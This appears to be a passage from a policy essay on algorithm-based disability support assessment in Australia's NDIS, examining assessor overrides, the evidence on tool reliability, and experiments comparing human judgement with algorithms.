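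### How discretion returns in the scoring

Even when a method's result is binding, assessors can influence the budget through how they record the answers used to calculate it. Lipsky found that frontline workers were good at regaining powers that managers had tried to remove.

One of Lipsky's examples comes from American veterans' hospitals, whose rules barred doctors from treating outpatients except those who needed tests before a planned admission. Doctors put patients on the pre-admission list, but the hospitals admitted very few of them. When outpatient treatment became legal, one hospital took 148 people into its new outpatient programme in five months, while its pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73. He inferred that the doctors had been using the list to give the treatment they thought patients needed.

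In Boston, housing staff used similar methods for a worse purpose, and a rule meant to stop biased choices mostly made them harder to see. In 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, the city's housing authority told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees wanted to keep serving the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told those applicants how to qualify as emergencies and made sure to find their files in an office that often lost them. Some project managers didn't report vacancies to the central office.

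The closest parallel to Ruth's assessment comes from a child welfare agency in the American Midwest. Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The state required caseworkers to complete the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS, which is unrelated to the Australian brain injury scale with the same initials. Its designers meant it to help staff communicate about a child's needs and plan services. The state also used the scores to calculate payments to foster parents, and paid more for children with greater needs.

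When foster parents thought the payment was too low, caseworkers changed the scores until the tool produced a higher amount. Their motive was understandable, because a foster parent who felt underpaid might give up the placement and the child would have to move again. Eighteen of the 20 people interviewed were frustrated with the tool's inflexibility, and ten said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues how to get around it. The method also penalised success, because the payment fell at the next six-monthly assessment if a child recovered. Several staff said the assessments had come to be about the payment, with little attention to the child's mental health.

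The interviews cover only one agency and do not show how many scores caseworkers changed or by how much. But Ruth's NDIS assessor would have similar incentives if they knew which of the defensible ratings for dressing led to sixteen hours.

An agency could respond by training assessors better, auditing their ratings and hiding the link between ratings and money. Audits would catch crude cases, such as an assessor who gives everyone the top score, but would be less useful for choices between "weekly" and "daily". Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, watched caseworkers in Norway's welfare agency piece together a person's needs from many small clues. The caseworkers often did not record why they followed one clue and not another. More detailed instructions may not fix this either. Evans and Harris argue that more rules can create more discretion,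 and Lipsky gave the example of welfare regulations so long and contradictory that staff could enforce them only selectively.

An open override keeps the original answers and records the reasons for the change, so a supervisor can see who makes exceptions and for whom. If assessors use their discretion in the scoring instead, by inflating scores, the supervisor can't see either. If the agency later uses its records to update the budget method, the inflated scores will also make a "daily" need appear to take fewer hours than it does, and the agency may then give less to people whose assessors scored them honestly.

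That is a good reason to allow overrides, but allowing them would not end the practice. The veterans' hospital still had 73 patients on its pre-admission list after the rules changed. An assessor who has to write a page of reasons for an override may still find it easier to tick a different box.

Researchers use the term "digital discretion" for technology's influence on, or replacement of, frontline judgement. *Digital Discretion*, by Busch and Henriksen, reviewed 44 articles on it published up to January 2017, and *Research on digital discretion* (Johansson, 2025) reviewed 168. Busch and Henriksen noted that researchers had paid less attention to whether digital discretion changes policy outcomes. In *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism*, Svensson reported on caseworkers in five Swedish municipalities that had automated parts of social assistance.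 They said they could have more time with clients and felt more secure in using their discretion.

### When an override reduces errors

The disagreement depends partly on whether overrides correct more errors than they introduce. In an invented example, a tool classifies 1,000 people and gives 100 of them the wrong level of support, including some whose answers are accurate but whom the rules fit badly. Assessors override 60 of the 100 wrong results, correcting 48 and replacing the other 12 with levels that are also wrong. If they left every correct result alone, errors would fall from 100 to 52.

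In practice they will also override some of the 900 correct results, and each time they do so they create a new error.

| Share of correct results overridden | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 52 |
| 3% | 27 | 79 |
| About 5.3% | 48 | 100 |
| 8% | 72 | 124 |

The override helps when assessors change 3% of the tool's correct results. At 8%, it leaves more people with the wrong support than the tool alone would have, even though the assessors correct nearly half of the tool's mistakes. Correct results outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so changing even a small share of the correct ones adds many errors.

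The general condition needs three quantities. Let *e* be the share of all results that the tool gets wrong, *c* the share of those wrong results that assessors put right, and *f* the share of correct results that they override. The override reduces the number of errors if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

which is the same as

f < (e × c) / (1 − e)

In the example, the break-even rate is 0.10 × 0.48 / 0.90, or about 5.3%. If the tool got 5% of results wrong and assessors corrected the same share of them, the break-even rate would fall to about 2.5%. If the tool got 20% wrong, it would rise to 12%. Assessors who improve on a poor tool's results could therefore make a better tool's results worse, so an agency that improves its tool should check whether the override still helps.

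### When too little support is worse than too much

So far every error has counted equally. Most people would say leaving Ruth in bed is worse than paying for a few hours of support she didn't need. Let *w* be how many times worse it is to give too little than to give too much.

Suppose the 48 results that assessors corrected had all been too low, and every needless override gives someone too much support. If too little support is w times as bad as too much, then at a needless override rate of 8%, overrides prevent 48 × w units of harm and cause 72, so they help on balance if w is above 1.5. If w is 2, the break-even rate is about 10.7%, double the rate when the two errors are equally bad.

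The weighting counts against the override if assessors use it to save money. Suppose that the 48 corrected results had all been too generous and that every needless override is a cut. At a rate of only 3%, the 27 needless cuts count for 54, more than the 48 corrections. Assessors could use the override this way. Evans and Harris discuss a study of English social work teams in which overworked staff made informal judgements that tended to support rationing. An agency that mainly fears giving too little could let assessors raise a result but not lower it.

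The right value of w also depends on how the scheme is funded. If total spending is capped, giving Ruth more hours than she needs leaves somebody else with too few. Someone who thinks w is large when considering only Ruth might therefore choose a smaller value for the whole scheme.

### Limiting the number of overrides

Counting errors also gives a missing half-hour of care the same weight as a missing night. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, instead consider how much each override would gain, and ask how a caseworker should use a limited number of them. In their model of homelessness services, two households compete for one place, and the default rule gives it to the more vulnerable one. A caseworker may override the rule when the other household would benefit more, but should do so only if the gain is at least as large as what she can expect from saving the override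 for later.

Suppose an official has two decisions left and one override. Half of all cases would gain nothing from an override, and the other half would gain an average of six hours of home care a week. Saving the override for the last case is then worth three hours on average, so she should use it now only on someone who would gain at least three. How many overrides she uses depends on how the gains are spread out. She should wait for the enormous gains if there are a few of them and most others are modest, but use her overrides earlier if all the gains are similar. Doubling every gain would not change which cases she should override, because it would also double the value of waiting.

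A cap like this would ease much of the worry about spending, but it would bring back some of the unfairness. Colin might miss out because his case came up in June, after the delegate had used her last override. Pokharel and colleagues studied records from homelessness services in St. Louis and found that caseworkers departed from the usual pattern most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. They caution that staffing and intake schedules could also explain this.

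The larger problem is that the caseworker in the model always knows how much an override would gain and never changes a result that was already right (*f* is zero in the notation above). Some evidence suggests that real caseworkers have useful knowledge. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), another study of homelessness services, found that caseworkers' departures from the usual rule fitted well with machine-learning predictions of outcomes, which the caseworkers could not see. But their discretion also tended to favour less vulnerable people, and an agency that wants to put the most vulnerable first might count those departures as mistakes.

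### What an agency would have to measure

For a particular tool and group of assessors, the argument depends mostly on *e*, *c* and *f*. The weight *w* is partly a political choice, though evidence about the harm from missing care should inform it.

To find the tool's error rate, an agency needs an assessment of how much support people need that does not depend on the tool. It could ask a panel of experienced clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results. The clinicians might disagree with each other, which would make the error rate uncertain. Appeals are a poor substitute for a panel, because people who got too much support don't appeal and many who got too little are too ill or tired to try.

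The agency could then compare the assessors' overrides with the panel's view. It would count how many of the tool's wrong results the assessors corrected and how many of its right results they changed. The total number of overrides is much easier to collect but cannot replace these counts. In the example, a needless override rate of 3% produces 87 overrides, of which 48 correct an error. A worse group of assessors could also make 87 overrides but correct only ten errors.

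An agency that does not allow overrides could still collect some of this evidence. It could leave the budget unchanged but ask assessors to write down the level they would have chosen, then compare their answers with the panel's. Ruth's assessor would write sixteen hours, and the agency would learn whether the panel's figure was closer to sixteen or to ten. Assessors may be more generous when the figure has no effect, so a limited trial with real overrides would give better evidence.

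## How accurately the tools measure support needs

The case for allowing overrides depends partly on how often a support-needs tool is wrong, which researchers seldom measure directly. They usually report reliability and validity, and a tool can be reliable without being valid.

A tool is reliable if a person whose needs have not changed gets the same score whoever interviews her, and valid if the score tracks the help she needs. Suppose Ruth needs 10 hours of help in an ordinary week and 40 in a week of relapse, and she spends ten weeks of the year in relapse. She needs an average of just under 16 hours a week. If five assessors each ask about a typical week, all five will arrive at 10 hours. Their agreement makes the tool look reliable, but the result is not valid because it falls nearly six hours a week short of her average need.

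Researchers often express agreement between assessors as a kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by guessing:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors sort 100 people into high and low need. They agree about 80 people, and would have agreed about 50 by guessing. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Assessors with a kappa of 0.6 can therefore disagree about one person in five.

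### Errors near a cut-off

Random errors do the most damage near the boundary between two funding levels. Imagine a tool on which a person needs 55 points for the higher level, and on which people's scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 20 points. The typical random error in one person's score is

typical error = 20 × √(1 − reliability)

where reliability is a number between 0 and 1. If errors follow a bell curve, people who should get the higher level will score too low for it this often:

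| Reliability | Typical error | True score of 58 | True score of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 6 points | 31% | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 10 points | 38% | 7% |

Test designers would usually call a reliability of 0.91 excellent. Even so, if the cut-off is 55, a person whose true score is 58 has a 31% chance of scoring below it and getting less support than the rules intend. A person whose true score is 52 has the same chance of getting more than intended. A formula that adds a little money for every point has no cut-offs, but measurement error then makes nearly everyone's budget slightly wrong.

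### The published studies of I-CAN

According to the NDIA's *Developing a new support needs assessment*, I-CAN is "the gold standard of available, validated needs assessment tools" and has been through multiple studies across a range of disability groups. Most of those studies are old. In answer to a question about research since 2016, the Centre for Disability Studies, which developed the tool, refers readers to its full publication list, *I-CAN Published articles and chapters* (2025), which contains 13 items from 2003 to 2016, some of them conference abstracts. V. C. Riches, the lead author of the articles that introduced the tool, is an author of all 13. The Centre launched version 6 in 2022, so none of these publications can have tested the finished version.

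The best result comes from version 4.2. In *I-CAN: The Classification and Prediction of Support Needs*, Arnold, Riches and Stancliffe (2014) wrote rules that sorted people into classes of support need and compared the results with expert clinical judgement. In a sample of 49 people, kappa was 0.94, which means the rules and the experts disagreed about roughly two of them. With so few people, the rate of disagreement in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, which is a wide enough range to change the result of the break-even calculation in the previous section.

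The same researchers measured internal consistency in 186 people and found values from 0.73 to 0.91. Internal consistency is how closely the items in a scale rise and fall together. It does not show whether two assessors would score Ruth alike, because an assessor could rate all her mobility items too low and still be consistent.

In *Does a measure of support needs predict funding need* (2015), Arnold, Riches and Stancliffe also tested whether I-CAN could predict funding. They used a brief research version with people who already had individual funding packages and stable support, and compared it with the Inventory for Client and Agency Planning (ICAP), which measures skills and challenging behaviour. I-CAN items predicted people's funding best, and adding the ICAP did not improve the prediction. The prediction was also strong when the researchers counted only items marked as funded supports,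 but that test is close to circular because those items already record which supports a person gets money for.

The benchmark in that study was the funding planners had already allocated. If the planners had given too little to people with mental illness, a tool that reproduced their decisions perfectly would also have given too little. Some evidence suggests that existing spending is a poor guide to need. Arnold, Riches, Parmenter and colleagues (2009) reported good reliability overall in *The I-CAN*, but found that staffing and other organisational factors, apart from individual need, played a significant role in resource allocation. Two people with the same needs might therefore get different amounts because they live in differently run houses.

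At least one comparison comes from outside the group that developed the tool. For *The relationship between predicted disability support costs and the assessment methodology used*, Mason and Crowson (2016) had 30 people with intellectual disability in Queensland complete I-CAN, the ICAP and an American tool called the Supports Intensity Scale. Their conference abstract reports that the tools predicted different support needs and that this might affect funding, but gives no figures. If the tools predict different needs for the same person, an agency's choice of tool changes some people's budgets before any assessor exercises judgement.

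### Psychologists' doubts and the official replies

The Guardian's *NDIS tool to determine support not tested on variety of disability types* reported that several experts questioned the evidence for I-CAN after the NDIA announced in September 2025 that it had chosen the tool. Kelly Gough, president of the Australian Psychological Society, saw strengths in I-CAN but said members doubted how well it captured acquired brain injury and psychosocial disability (disability arising from a mental health condition). Marjorie Collins, president of the Institute of Clinical Psychologists, accepted that the tool was reliable for people with intellectual disability but said it would be "reprehensible" to use it for all adult participants without further testing.

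Gough also pointed out that allied health professionals had carried out the assessments in the validation studies, but the NDIA did not plan to require that background. The agency's later promise about the qualifications of its first 80 assessors only partly addresses this. If it later hires people without clinical training, the published results may not apply to their assessments.

The NDIA replied that I-CAN was appropriate for all disability types and that researchers had tested it extensively in real-world settings. It also called the tool "the starting point for developing a tailored tool". The developer's chief executive, Mary-Ann O'Donovan, also described I-CAN as evidence-based and as a starting point in an NDIA release. These claims are in some tension, because the more the agency changes the tool, the less the existing studies apply to it.

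In *Fast Facts* (2025), the Australian Autism Alliance welcomed the trial of a single tool and the use of a wider assessment around it. However, it did not endorse the tool for autistic participants and considers its suitability for them "unproven".

Criticism sharpened in 2026. According to abilityNEWS, a daily bulletin, a registered psychologist argued in the Daily Telegraph in August that nobody had validated the adapted I-CAN for setting individual budgets and that it could leave people underfunded. The Australian Psychological Society called the evidence weak. The NDIA replied that it would not rely on one instrument alone and that further testing would follow. In September, Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, cited an independent researcher's Senate submission as showing that the planned tool lacked proper validation and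 independent review. She also reported that the software might legally count as a medical device, which would need approval from Australia's medicines and devices regulator.

The 2014 and 2015 papers are validation studies of I-CAN, so the claim that nobody has validated it is too sweeping. The criticism is much stronger when applied to the process that will set Ruth's budget, because the listed research does not cover the customised interview, the added questionnaire and the conversion into dollars working together. The Australian Psychological Society has a professional interest in this issue, because it is campaigning to keep psychologists' role in assessment, but readers can check this gap against the developer's own list of research.

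The NDIA also notes that a programme for older Australians with disability has used another customised version for more than four years. Long use alone doesn't show that the scores are right, but the programme's records could be useful if they showed how often assessors disagreed or clients successfully challenged their scores. The agency, the University of Melbourne and the Centre for Disability Studies plan five years of further research, so the developer will help to test its own tool. Much of this work will take place after participants have started receiving budgets.

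### The Supports Intensity Scale

Several American states use the Supports Intensity Scale (SIS) to set budgets. It resembles I-CAN, but assessors rate how much time support takes each day as well as its type and how often a person needs it. This makes converting scores to hours somewhat more direct.

The SIS has a larger research literature than I-CAN. *A Systematic Review of the Assessment of Support Needs* covered 86 studies and nine instruments, and cited many more studies of the SIS. It found significant associations between support needs and the resources people received. Because of its scope, the review is a poor guide to how either tool works for people whose only disability is physical or psychiatric.

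The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), which publishes the SIS, summarises the research in *Evidence for the Reliability and Validity of the Supports Intensity Scales*. AAIDD argues that older funding systems paid little attention to individual needs and that an objective measure gives governments a more defensible basis for spending. The comparison is reasonable because an agency that rejects an imperfect tool still has to allocate money somehow. ScienceBlog's *Supports Intensity Scale is effective for identifying needs in people with intellectual disability* (2009) reports the claim that the SIS can predict funding, based on 274 adults who were already receiving money from a state agency. As with I-CAN, predicting funding shows that a tool is accurate only if the funding was right.

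Morin and Cobigo (2009), in *Reliability of the Supports Intensity Scale*, studied the French version of the scale and separated disagreement between interviewers from disagreement between respondents. A mother and a support worker may describe the same man differently, and better interviewer training won't remove that difference.

Colorado doubted the reliability and validity of its existing assessment for publicly funded long-term care, so it hired a consultancy to pilot a replacement and test it item by item. The Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing's *Colorado Assessment Reliability Analyses Report* (2020) devotes nearly 40 pages to items with a kappa below 0.6 and possible remedies. The report warns that the structure of the pilot probably affected the results too. If an agency published this much detail for I-CAN, participants could see which of their answers another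 assessor might have scored differently.

### The 2023 aged care trial

Australia's aged care system uses the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to work out how much help older people should get at home. An assessor enters the answers, and an algorithm can assign the person to one of eight funding levels in the Support at Home programme. Officials began a three-month trial of the IAT in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. They asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the data, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) later released the review under freedom of information law.

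Despite the large total, there was little data on some problems. Assessors used many of the questionnaires within the IAT only when a person met certain criteria. Fewer than 3% of people, or at most about 660, completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria. Spread evenly over eight levels, 660 people would give only about 80 per level, and in practice some levels would have far fewer. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

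Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. It did not review the model that officials were building. It called the possible role of a human in the final funding decision an important limitation on its opinion, and it did not examine whether the system would work well enough without a human making that decision. The firm thought it prudent to run such systems for a period before they affected funding, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

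In November 2025, the department told assessors to accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. In talking points for assessment organisations, it cited the 22,000 assessments and the 11 "clinically validated tools" within the IAT. Neither fact resolves the question Taylor Fry left open. A validated depression scale measures depression, but evidence is still needed on how much help a person with a given score should get. Later testing may have provided that evidence, but the department cannot use the 2023 review as evidence for a system without human decisions.

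The standard used to set the levels is also a problem. The trial data included the services that assessors recommended, and the department was still working out how to turn those recommendations into funding. Three months of assessments could not show how people fared afterwards. Critics can fairly object that levels built this way reflect expert opinion about need, which may differ from the help that would have prevented a fall or kept an exhausted wife from giving up as a carer. The 2014 I-CAN study has the same weakness, because its benchmark was clinicians' judgement.

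Outcomes would also be hard to use as a benchmark, because they can take years to appear and depend on more than the support a person receives. For example, a woman with an adequate budget may still fall because of a loose rug. Expert ratings may be the best available starting point. A model fitted to many of them can average out individual assessors' quirks, but it will reproduce any mistake that most of the experts share.

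### People whose needs are hardest to measure

Good average results can hide serious problems in a small group. If a study of 1,000 people includes 20 with one rare condition and the tool misclassifies half of them, those errors add only one percentage point to the overall error rate.

For people like Ruth, the timing of the interview may affect the score. The NDIA's December working group had the same concern about psychosocial disability. The agency could measure how much timing matters by interviewing the same people several times over a year and comparing their scores with a diary of the support they used. A single test of whether two assessors agree on the same afternoon would not measure the effect of timing.

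Psychosocial disability is also hard to rate because people don't always do what they are able to do. A man with schizophrenia may know how to cook and wash but do neither for days unless somebody prompts him. An assessor who asks what he can do will record much less need than one who asks what he does without prompting. Collins knew of no publication that tested whether I-CAN validly measures psychosocial disability, autism or acquired brain injury. The 2009 research gives the NDIA's claim some backing, because it included people with various disabilities and found that the scales distinguished different intensities of support. But distinguishing people with high needs from people with low needs is easier than setting the right budget for one person.

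There may never be enough people with a rare condition for a conventional validation study. When the condition also progresses quickly, as motor neurone disease often does, a score that was accurate in March may be much too low by June. The NDIA is working with Rare Voices Australia, an organisation for people with rare diseases, to recruit participants with complex needs for paid testing, according to abilityNEWS. The work should finish by December, about four months before the rollout begins. That leaves time to find obvious faults in the questions, but not to follow people for a year as their conditions worsen.

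People with complex communication needs face a different risk because the assessment is mainly a conversation. If a woman uses a communication device or depends on a relative to interpret her signals, the score may partly measure how well others understand her. The disagreement between respondents that Morin and Cobigo studied is especially important for this group. Helen Dickinson, a professor of public service research, raised a related concern in The Guardian and called for tests with First Nations people and people from other cultural and language backgrounds.

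### Measurement error and the case for an override

Unreliability alone is not a good reason to let an assessor replace a score. Suppose a woman's true score is 58 but chance errors in the interview give her 53. Her assessor can't tell that the score is five points too low. The assessor's own judgement also contains errors, which may be larger. Assessors in the Colorado pilot disagreed on some items even with standard questions, so they might disagree more if an agency simply asked them how many hours of support a person needs.

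A second interview by a different assessor is a better remedy for random error, but the agency has to be careful about how it uses the result. Take the tool with a reliability of 0.91 and suppose the errors in the two interviews are independent. If people can keep the higher of their two scores, the chance that someone with a true score of 58 misses the higher level falls from 31% to about 10%. But the chance that someone with a true score of 52, who should get the lower level, gets the higher one rises from 31% to about 52%. If the agency averages the two scores, both chances of error fall to about 24%.

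Repeat interviews would not help Ruth if every assessor asked about a typical week. Her assessor knows about her relapses, which is a better reason for an override than a general belief that scores are unreliable. But a better question about relapses would help more people than an override would, including those whose assessors are less observant. For a very rare condition, there may never be enough cases to write a good rule, so individual judgement is most justified there. Most assessors will never have met anyone with the condition, however, and would need advice from a specialist who has.

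## Experiments on people who may change an algorithm's result

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared expert judgement with fixed formulas, mostly in fields where people can later check which was right. Very few of these experiments involve disability assessors, but they give some idea of when people who can change a result tend to improve it and when they tend to make it worse.

### Clinicians against formulas

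Meehl set out the comparison in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He separated collecting information about a person from combining it into a prediction. A clinician combines the information in her head, while a mechanical method uses a rule fixed beforehand, such as a regression, table or checklist, so the same information always produces the same prediction. Ruth's NDIS assessment is mechanical in this sense, even though an assessor chooses the ratings.

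The few studies available in 1954 mostly favoured the mechanical method. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the preface Meehl added in 1996, in which he wrote that later studies overwhelmingly favoured it too. Meehl cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Grove and colleagues, published in 2000, and said that no more than 5% of its 136 studies favoured the clinician. The published count was 8, or about 6%. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate. By 2006, researchers had compared mental health practitioners with statistical methods across 67 studies, and the statistical methods were about 13% more accurate in the most rigorous of these.

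Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. Two hours of conversation with Ruth therefore may not make her assessor a better judge than the method. The assessor may learn about the relapses from the interview, but will also form impressions that have little to do with need.

Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that prediction rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Usually, the method that cleared more people of a disease also missed more cases. A hospital that cared mainly about missed cases might therefore choose a different method from one that wanted to spare patients unnecessary tests.

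All these studies compare a clinician working alone with a formula working alone. But in an override, the assessor sees the tool's result and changes it only when she disagrees. She could do better than either a clinician or a formula alone if she knew when to disagree. The 2015 review likewise notes that the rules it covers might perform differently if clinicians used them to support their judgement.

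### Small adjustments to a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people may alter a forecast. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American school students on a mathematics test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that its forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

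Only 32% of participants who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones chose the model. In another group, participants could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it. The groups that could make changes also made smaller errors on average, mainly because more of their members used the model.

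The size of the permitted change had little effect on whether people chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5 and 68% by up to 2. Those who used the model with the tightest limit changed its forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles.

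In these experiments, the main benefit of letting people make small changes to an algorithm's results was that they were more willing to use it. NDIS assessors have to use the tool whether they like it or not, so offering them a small override would not bring that benefit. It might bring a smaller one if staff who resented the tool less were also less inclined to inflate the scores.

A tight limit also does little for someone whom the rules fit badly. If a delegate could adjust a budget by 10%, Ruth would get 11 hours a week, not 16. The limit worked well in the experiments partly because the participants had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments made forecasts worse, and in such conditions a limit mostly prevents damage.

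### Which results people accept

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result despite evidence that it is wrong. If it is strong, staff will seldom override results, even where the rules allow it. Some research suggests that people do favour advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

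This seems to contradict the reluctance in the forecasting experiments, but participants in those experiments already knew how large the model's errors were. In earlier work, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people were willing to rely on an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. Many then abandoned it, even if it had been more accurate than the human forecaster. A new NDIS assessor may therefore trust the method too much at first and too little after seeing it make mistakes.

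In three experiments in the Netherlands, published together in 2023, researchers tested for automation bias in public decisions. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some thought the prediction came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, though people could still defer too readily to both.

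The second experiment, with 904 people, tested for selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. It is unclear whether that alertness would last.

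*‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers and found that they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers can catch a faulty recommendation, but a good one will do little to correct their own mistakes. If Ruth's assessor behaves the same way, the override will be about as good as the opinion the assessor formed before seeing the ten hours.

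In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran an online experiment in which people who were not judges predicted whether criminal defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone and could not tell how accurate they or the score had been. Seeing the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. An agency that audits only its tool for discrimination would miss this kind of effect, because it arises when people use the result.

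### When a combination beats both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

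Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
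| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

Seeing the system's output helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better by using either the person or the system alone, whichever performed better. The gain for creative tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform.

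Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with earlier experiments that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. In one task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another task, people identified birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's help 90%.

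With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by four points, so the participants must have wrongly overridden at least four of every 73 correct answers from the AI, or about 5%. With the birds, accuracy rose by 17 points. The AI got 27 of every 100 answers wrong, so the participants must have corrected at least 17 of those 27, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

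An agency then needs to know whether assessors working alone would judge support needs better than the tool does. Nobody has published that comparison for the NDIS method. The answer could also differ between groups of participants. A formula fitted to thousands of people with intellectual disability may be more accurate than most assessors for that group, but less accurate than a specialist when the person has a rare condition. An override that applied to everyone would then make assessments worse for the first group while improving them for the second.

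The AI systems in these experiments are several years old. Newer systems would probably outperform people more often, and if the pattern held, human changes would then be harmful more often. This matters less for support-needs tools, because most are fixed rules or regressions that do not improve when AI does.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the system only the parts of the work it does better. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In a support assessment, the method might calculate the hours for ordinary daily tasks while an assessor set the amount for needs that the questionnaire doesn't cover. Ruth's assessor could add help for relapses without changing the ten hours.

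### Child protection workers with a risk score

Experiments in real agencies are rare, but they are more informative than laboratory experiments, whose participants have little reason to worry about a wrong answer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases before deciding whether to release a defendant. Because only one judge took part, it is hard to know how far any result applies to other judges.

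A much larger trial took place in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children and about 170 child protection workers. The workers met in teams each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and had only minutes for each family. For a randomly chosen group of households, the team could look up each child's score, from 1 to 20, which predicted the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Workers did not have to consult or follow the score. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

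The score was informative but far from perfect. If we picked one child who later went into care and one who didn't, the first would have the higher score about 76% of the time. The score drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and took no account of the new allegation. In training, workers saw examples of what this could mean. A child with no history might score low, but a clear allegation of sexual abuse still required an investigation. Another child might score high because of old reports, even though the new call described nothing that counted as abuse or neglect under state law.

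Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4.6% of the time, so the result only just meets the usual 5% standard. They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

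Among the children the teams investigated, the share with injuries rose from 6% to about 11%. The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often, so they seem to have chosen better on grounds other than the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score freed workers from searching through old records, so that they could consider how the new allegation fitted the family's history. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases.

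The trial had no group of children whose cases were decided by the algorithm alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how an algorithm-only rule would have performed, and concluded that workers who had the score probably did better. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because it depends on assumptions about families whom nobody investigated.

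The trial's findings on discrimination are also more hopeful than those of Green and Chen's experiment. Without the score, workers investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. With the score, the gap mostly disappeared. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Ruth's case differs from these children's in two ways. A score of 18 did not commit the team to anything, so workers had no official result to override. They also knew what the caller had just reported, which was important information the tool lacked. Ruth's assessor enters most of the tool's information herself, so the only extra information she has is what the tool leaves out, such as the relapses. If the tool already accounts for the relapses properly, the extra six hours she wants may count them twice.

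### Recent trials with benefits staff

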